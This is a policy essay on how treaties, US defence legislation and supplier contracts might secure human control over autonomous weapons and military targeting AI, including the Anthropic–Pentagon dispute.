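A treaty that only willing states join could still achieve a lot. Its members could bar their armed forces and police from having autonomous weapons that target people, and make it a crime to use them. They could also forbid their companies to sell such weapons abroad, although an export ban would be hard to apply to cameras and processors that civilian drones also use. Drafters would have to decide what members may do in joint operations with allies that have not joined. The cluster munitions treaty allows joint operations with states that still use those weapons, and many NATO governments would want the same permission before joining a treaty without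 the United States.

A separate treaty cannot restrain states that stay out. 日本時事新聞 makes the case against one from Japan's position. If the United States, China, Russia and North Korea all stayed out, the treaty would limit Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. The argument is weaker for a country with no such neighbours. It is also weaker against a narrow ban on targeting people than against limits on weapons that attack ships or missiles.

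States could agree on a modest CCW protocol for everyone, including the major powers, and a stricter treaty for those who want it, provided that work on the treaty does not become an excuse for abandoning the protocol. Landmines are already regulated this way. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted the CCW's 1996 mine rules but refused the Ottawa ban.

### A treaty through the General Assembly

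The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote. This route would include countries outside the CCW and give the talks the UN's authority and staff. But the main military powers might not join the resulting treaty. In 2017 a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Support in the Assembly may also be smaller than the October vote implies. The 163 states asked the CCW to negotiate, and some might oppose moving the subject elsewhere. Governments that want to keep Russia and the United States in the talks have a reason to wait until 2028, and the new mandate makes waiting easier to justify.

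The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a closer precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the UN conference negotiating it. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote within a week. Several of the largest arms exporters supported that treaty, whereas a binding rule on autonomous weapons lacks such support. But if the experts complete a draft and one or two states refuse to make it binding, the others could put it to a vote in the General Assembly without starting again.

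## Can national law or company contracts secure human control?

A country can pass a law that binds its own armed forces without Russia's consent at the Geneva talks. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would make the Pentagon's standard of human judgment a legal duty, but Congress had not passed it by 5 December. Company contracts offer much weaker protection. When the AI company Anthropic tried to keep fully autonomous weapons out of its Pentagon contract, the Pentagon turned to a competitor.

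### What the Senate committee approved

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and authorise spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to Liang, the Republican majority accepted rules on autonomous weapons and military AI that came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and included substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

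Section 1647 of the committee's bill would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase already in Directive 3000.09. It would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the bill's definition of that responsibility has three parts: people must be able to oversee, interrupt or end a system's use of force, keep the system within US and international law, and understand the setting in which it operates.

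The bill backs this up with practical duties:

- Intervention: systems need a way to interrupt or end the use of force, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- Records: systems must keep the data and logic behind their selection of targets.
- Training: personnel must learn to question, override or disengage an AI system's output.
- Testing: the Pentagon's operational testing office must check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts.
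- Incidents: a central repository must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These duties cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, so they would apply to software that normally falls outside both the Pentagon's directive and the UN text. The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers by the risk they pose to its own personnel and to civilians, with a required level of human judgment for each tier. But the bill would not stop an officer from approving 50 buildings as targets in four minutes, because it sets no minimum review time and does not list the evidence the officer must see.

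The bill also does not require a human in the loop. A Phalanx gun with a human on the loop could meet the bill's definition of responsibility. A missile that searches for a target out of contact with its operators is harder to classify, because nobody could supervise it or intervene after launch. The Pentagon might argue that a preset timer counts as a means of termination. If a timer does not count, the bill would be stricter than the directive it builds on, which such a missile can satisfy by passing review.

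O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override President Trump's June order to rewrite the directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". This is partly right, because the Pentagon could no longer abandon human judgment altogether, but it could still replace approval of each strike with supervision.

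The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section creating a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports more than $1 billion in extra funding for uncrewed vessels. The Pentagon can use these technologies more widely under stricter rules if testing keeps up, but the planned cuts to its testing office would make that harder.

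### What happened to the bill

The House of Representatives passed its own version on 22 July, largely along party lines, according to MeriTalk. It takes a different approach to human control. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The update would have to address human responsibility, intervention, testing and record-keeping, but the Pentagon would decide what to say about each.

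Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticizes the House draft for not strengthening requirements for human control. The criticism is fair about binding duties, although the House text would bring decision-support software under the directive.

The Senate's version stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. Democrats kept it off the floor because they opposed the war with Iran and the growth in defence spending, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote on 14 July to move towards debating the bill failed 50 to 46, when it needed 60. Kelly had voted against the bill in committee, even though it contained his provision, because of its cost and the president's decision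 to go to war without Congress.

In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Senior members of both chambers can negotiate a compromise even if the full Senate never passes its own version, as they did for fiscal year 2025. Both chambers then vote on the compromise, usually in December or January.

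Neither chamber had passed a compromise by 5 December 2026, so none of these provisions was law. If only the House's approach survives the negotiations, the Pentagon will have to revise its policy but can still change the standard of judgment later.

### Five competing bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill on military AI in March 2026, and four more followed around the time the committee was writing its text. The bills differ mainly in whether they prescribe procedures or forbid particular uses.

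- Coons and Reed: the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) combines a policy of "maximizing autonomy" with review and verification. It would match the required level of human judgment to the risk to life.
- Kelly and Subramanyam: the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) concentrates on whether people understand the weapon and its setting. It would require realistic training and make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.
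- Slotkin: the Office of Sen. Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes three prohibited uses of AI. They cover nuclear launches, the surveillance of people in the United States, and autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment.
- Schiff: the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Operators would need to be able to shut a system down, and testers would have to include a realistic civilian presence.
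- Gillibrand: the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. According to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, it would also ban most fully autonomous weapons.

Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* says Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do. The words "class of engagements" could allow one commander to be responsible for a hundred strikes without approving any of them individually. That would make it easier to identify who was responsible after a bad strike, but would do less to prevent one.

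In July two House members, Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Tom Barrett, proposed a bill that comes closer to the popular idea of human control. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require oversight, approval or a human in the loop. It would also require non-AI checks on targets for five years, and it would exempt missile defence. An independent check, if it used a different source, could catch a mistake that passed unnoticed from a database into the targeting software, as apparently happened at Minab.

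The defense secretary could waive Slotkin's ban on autonomous lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. A weapon with Maven's record in early tests would not qualify, because Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts.

Averages can hide dangerous conditions, however. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Suppose a better system scored 90 per cent in clear weather but still only 30 per cent in snow. If one test in ten took place in snow, its overall accuracy would be:

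0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

That matches the analysts. The system could qualify for the waiver and then be used in a winter war, where it would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time. The condition works only if testers measure error rates separately for the circumstances in which the weapon will be used. Which errors they count also matters, since missing a tank is usually less serious than mistaking a bus for one.

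### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The principle that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons has unusually wide support. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. Their statement was not legally binding and provided no way to check compliance, but it showed that two rivals could agree on the principle while disagreeing about autonomous weapons in general.

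American rules on human control vary in strength. The 2024 framework barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in critical nuclear decisions, but Trump cancelled it less than two years later. A provision that Congress passed for fiscal year 2025 outlasted it. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its wording, under which AI "should not compromise" several nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

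That provision states a policy without forbidding any specific use of AI. The Senate committee's bill would go further by prohibiting AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023, but three years later it was still not law, which suggests that wide agreement on a principle is not enough to pass a law.

Even this rule would not cover some important uses of AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that part. Early warning raises a similar problem. If software reported incoming missiles and the president had ten minutes to respond, a human would make the decision, but possibly based only on that report.

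A categorical ban suits nuclear weapons because the decision to use them is rare, everyone knows who makes it, and no commander needs to delegate it to a machine, as one might to shoot down an incoming shell. Conventional war involves thousands of decisions by people of every rank. The nearest equivalent for conventional weapons is the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which also avoids having to define good judgment. The Senate committee's text includes no such ban and forbids autonomous lethal force only where "appropriate levels of human judgment" are missing.

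### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to impose a limit that Congress had not. It supplied the Pentagon with its Claude model and wanted contractual safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to insist on "any lawful use".

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because the technology was not yet reliable enough, according to Townhall's *The Curse of Being a Historian* (2026). This objection is narrower than the argument from human dignity, and it would no longer apply if the models became sufficiently reliable.

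The Pentagon rejected the safeguards in February. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and signed a contract with OpenAI instead, according to Just Security. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. The lawsuit could decide whether the government treated the company lawfully. But even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Anthropic's model on the company's terms, or establish that the law requires human control of weapons.

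Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, which is a good reason to let elected officials decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not withdraw its software during a war. But the developer may know more than the customer about how a model fails, and manufacturers are not ordinarily expected to sell a product for a purpose they consider unsafe. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit where the law doesn't specify how much human control a weapon needs.

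### Can a supplier's terms stand in for law?

A contract binds only the companies and agencies that sign it. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could choose other models. In June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in the Maven system. That work had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

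Suppliers also have trouble checking whether a customer is following the contract. Claude was part of Maven when the war on Iran began, yet Anthropic's chief executive could not say what Claude had contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. A company without access to classified records cannot reliably enforce a limit on how the military uses its product. It can build some limits into the model, but a request to compare two satellite images may not show how the answer will be used.

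Anthropic's disputed ban on fully autonomous weapons would also not have covered software that recommends targets to people, so the Pentagon could have accepted the ban and still hit the school. A contract that prohibited only what law or Pentagon policy already prohibits would add even less protection, because its limits would change whenever the policy did.

Anthropic's refusal did have political effects. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the dispute to the Senate bill, which would restrict both uses the company had objected to. Contracts could also help enforce a law, such as one requiring certification before purchase, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. If the same terms applied to all suppliers, the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching to a competitor.

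### What a statute adds

If section 1647 had been law in June 2026, Trump could still have ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, but it would have had to meet the statute's minimum requirements. A future president could not remove those requirements without a vote in Congress. The statute would also apply to the whole Defense Department, whichever company made the software.

Timing is another reason to legislate. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that controls become harder to impose once weapons are in service, because programmes gain political supporters, units come to depend on the equipment, and doctrine adapts to it. Requiring a stop function in a design is cheaper than adding one to 10,000 finished drones.

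### Where a statute remains weak

The Senate committee's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" but still lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is "appropriate", and its ban on autonomous lethal force depends on the same word. Just Security points out that the committee dropped Slotkin's waiver, which makes the ban stricter as written. But a defense secretary may not need a waiver if they can decide that very little judgment is appropriate.

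The proposals also barely address the pace of targeting. Airwars counted 17,000 targets for American and Israeli forces in 40 days of the war on Iran, an average of 425 a day. A military could meet every testing and training requirement for its software and staff and still have more targets than it can check properly. None of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before deploying it.

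Lawmakers disagree about how much room to leave for emergencies. The Coons–Reed bill would exempt certain systems from legal and review requirements, including some that the defense secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft (*Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*) that Congress should have to vote in favour before the military uses a high-risk system. A vote would make approval more public, but it could take too long when a new threat appears during a war. A waiver that expires after a few weeks unless Congress renews it would address both concerns better.

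Secrecy makes any of these rules hard to enforce. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the final text of the fiscal 2025 defence bill called for annual updates to lawmakers on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. These updates can help committees, but outsiders cannot use them if they stay classified. Lawmakers may not receive all the information the law requires, either. In December 2025 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, accused Hegseth's Pentagon of withholding required information and said its "lack of respect for the law" was "a huge problem", according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025). Smith belongs to the opposition, but his complaint concerned existing legal duties.

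Courts are unlikely to help, because American judges usually decline to review decisions about military targets. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. A federal appeals court dismissed the owners' claims in 2010 because ruling on them would have meant reassessing the president's decision to attack. Families in Minab would probably face the same obstacle, even if a statute had required better checks. Whistleblower protection, which Schiff's bill includes, might do more to expose violations, since most people who see them are insiders.

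Congress has more power over money. An earlier AI law set up a Pentagon steering committee without dedicated staff or a budget, and the Institute for Law & AI warned that its busy senior members might delegate the work to people with less authority. An incident repository without staff could have similar problems. Congress can also withhold funds to force compliance. Another section of the committee's bill would withhold 15 per cent of the travel budget of the Air Force secretary's office until Congress receives a strategy on nuclear missiles that an earlier law required. Lawmakers could impose the same penalty for missing reports on autonomous weapons.
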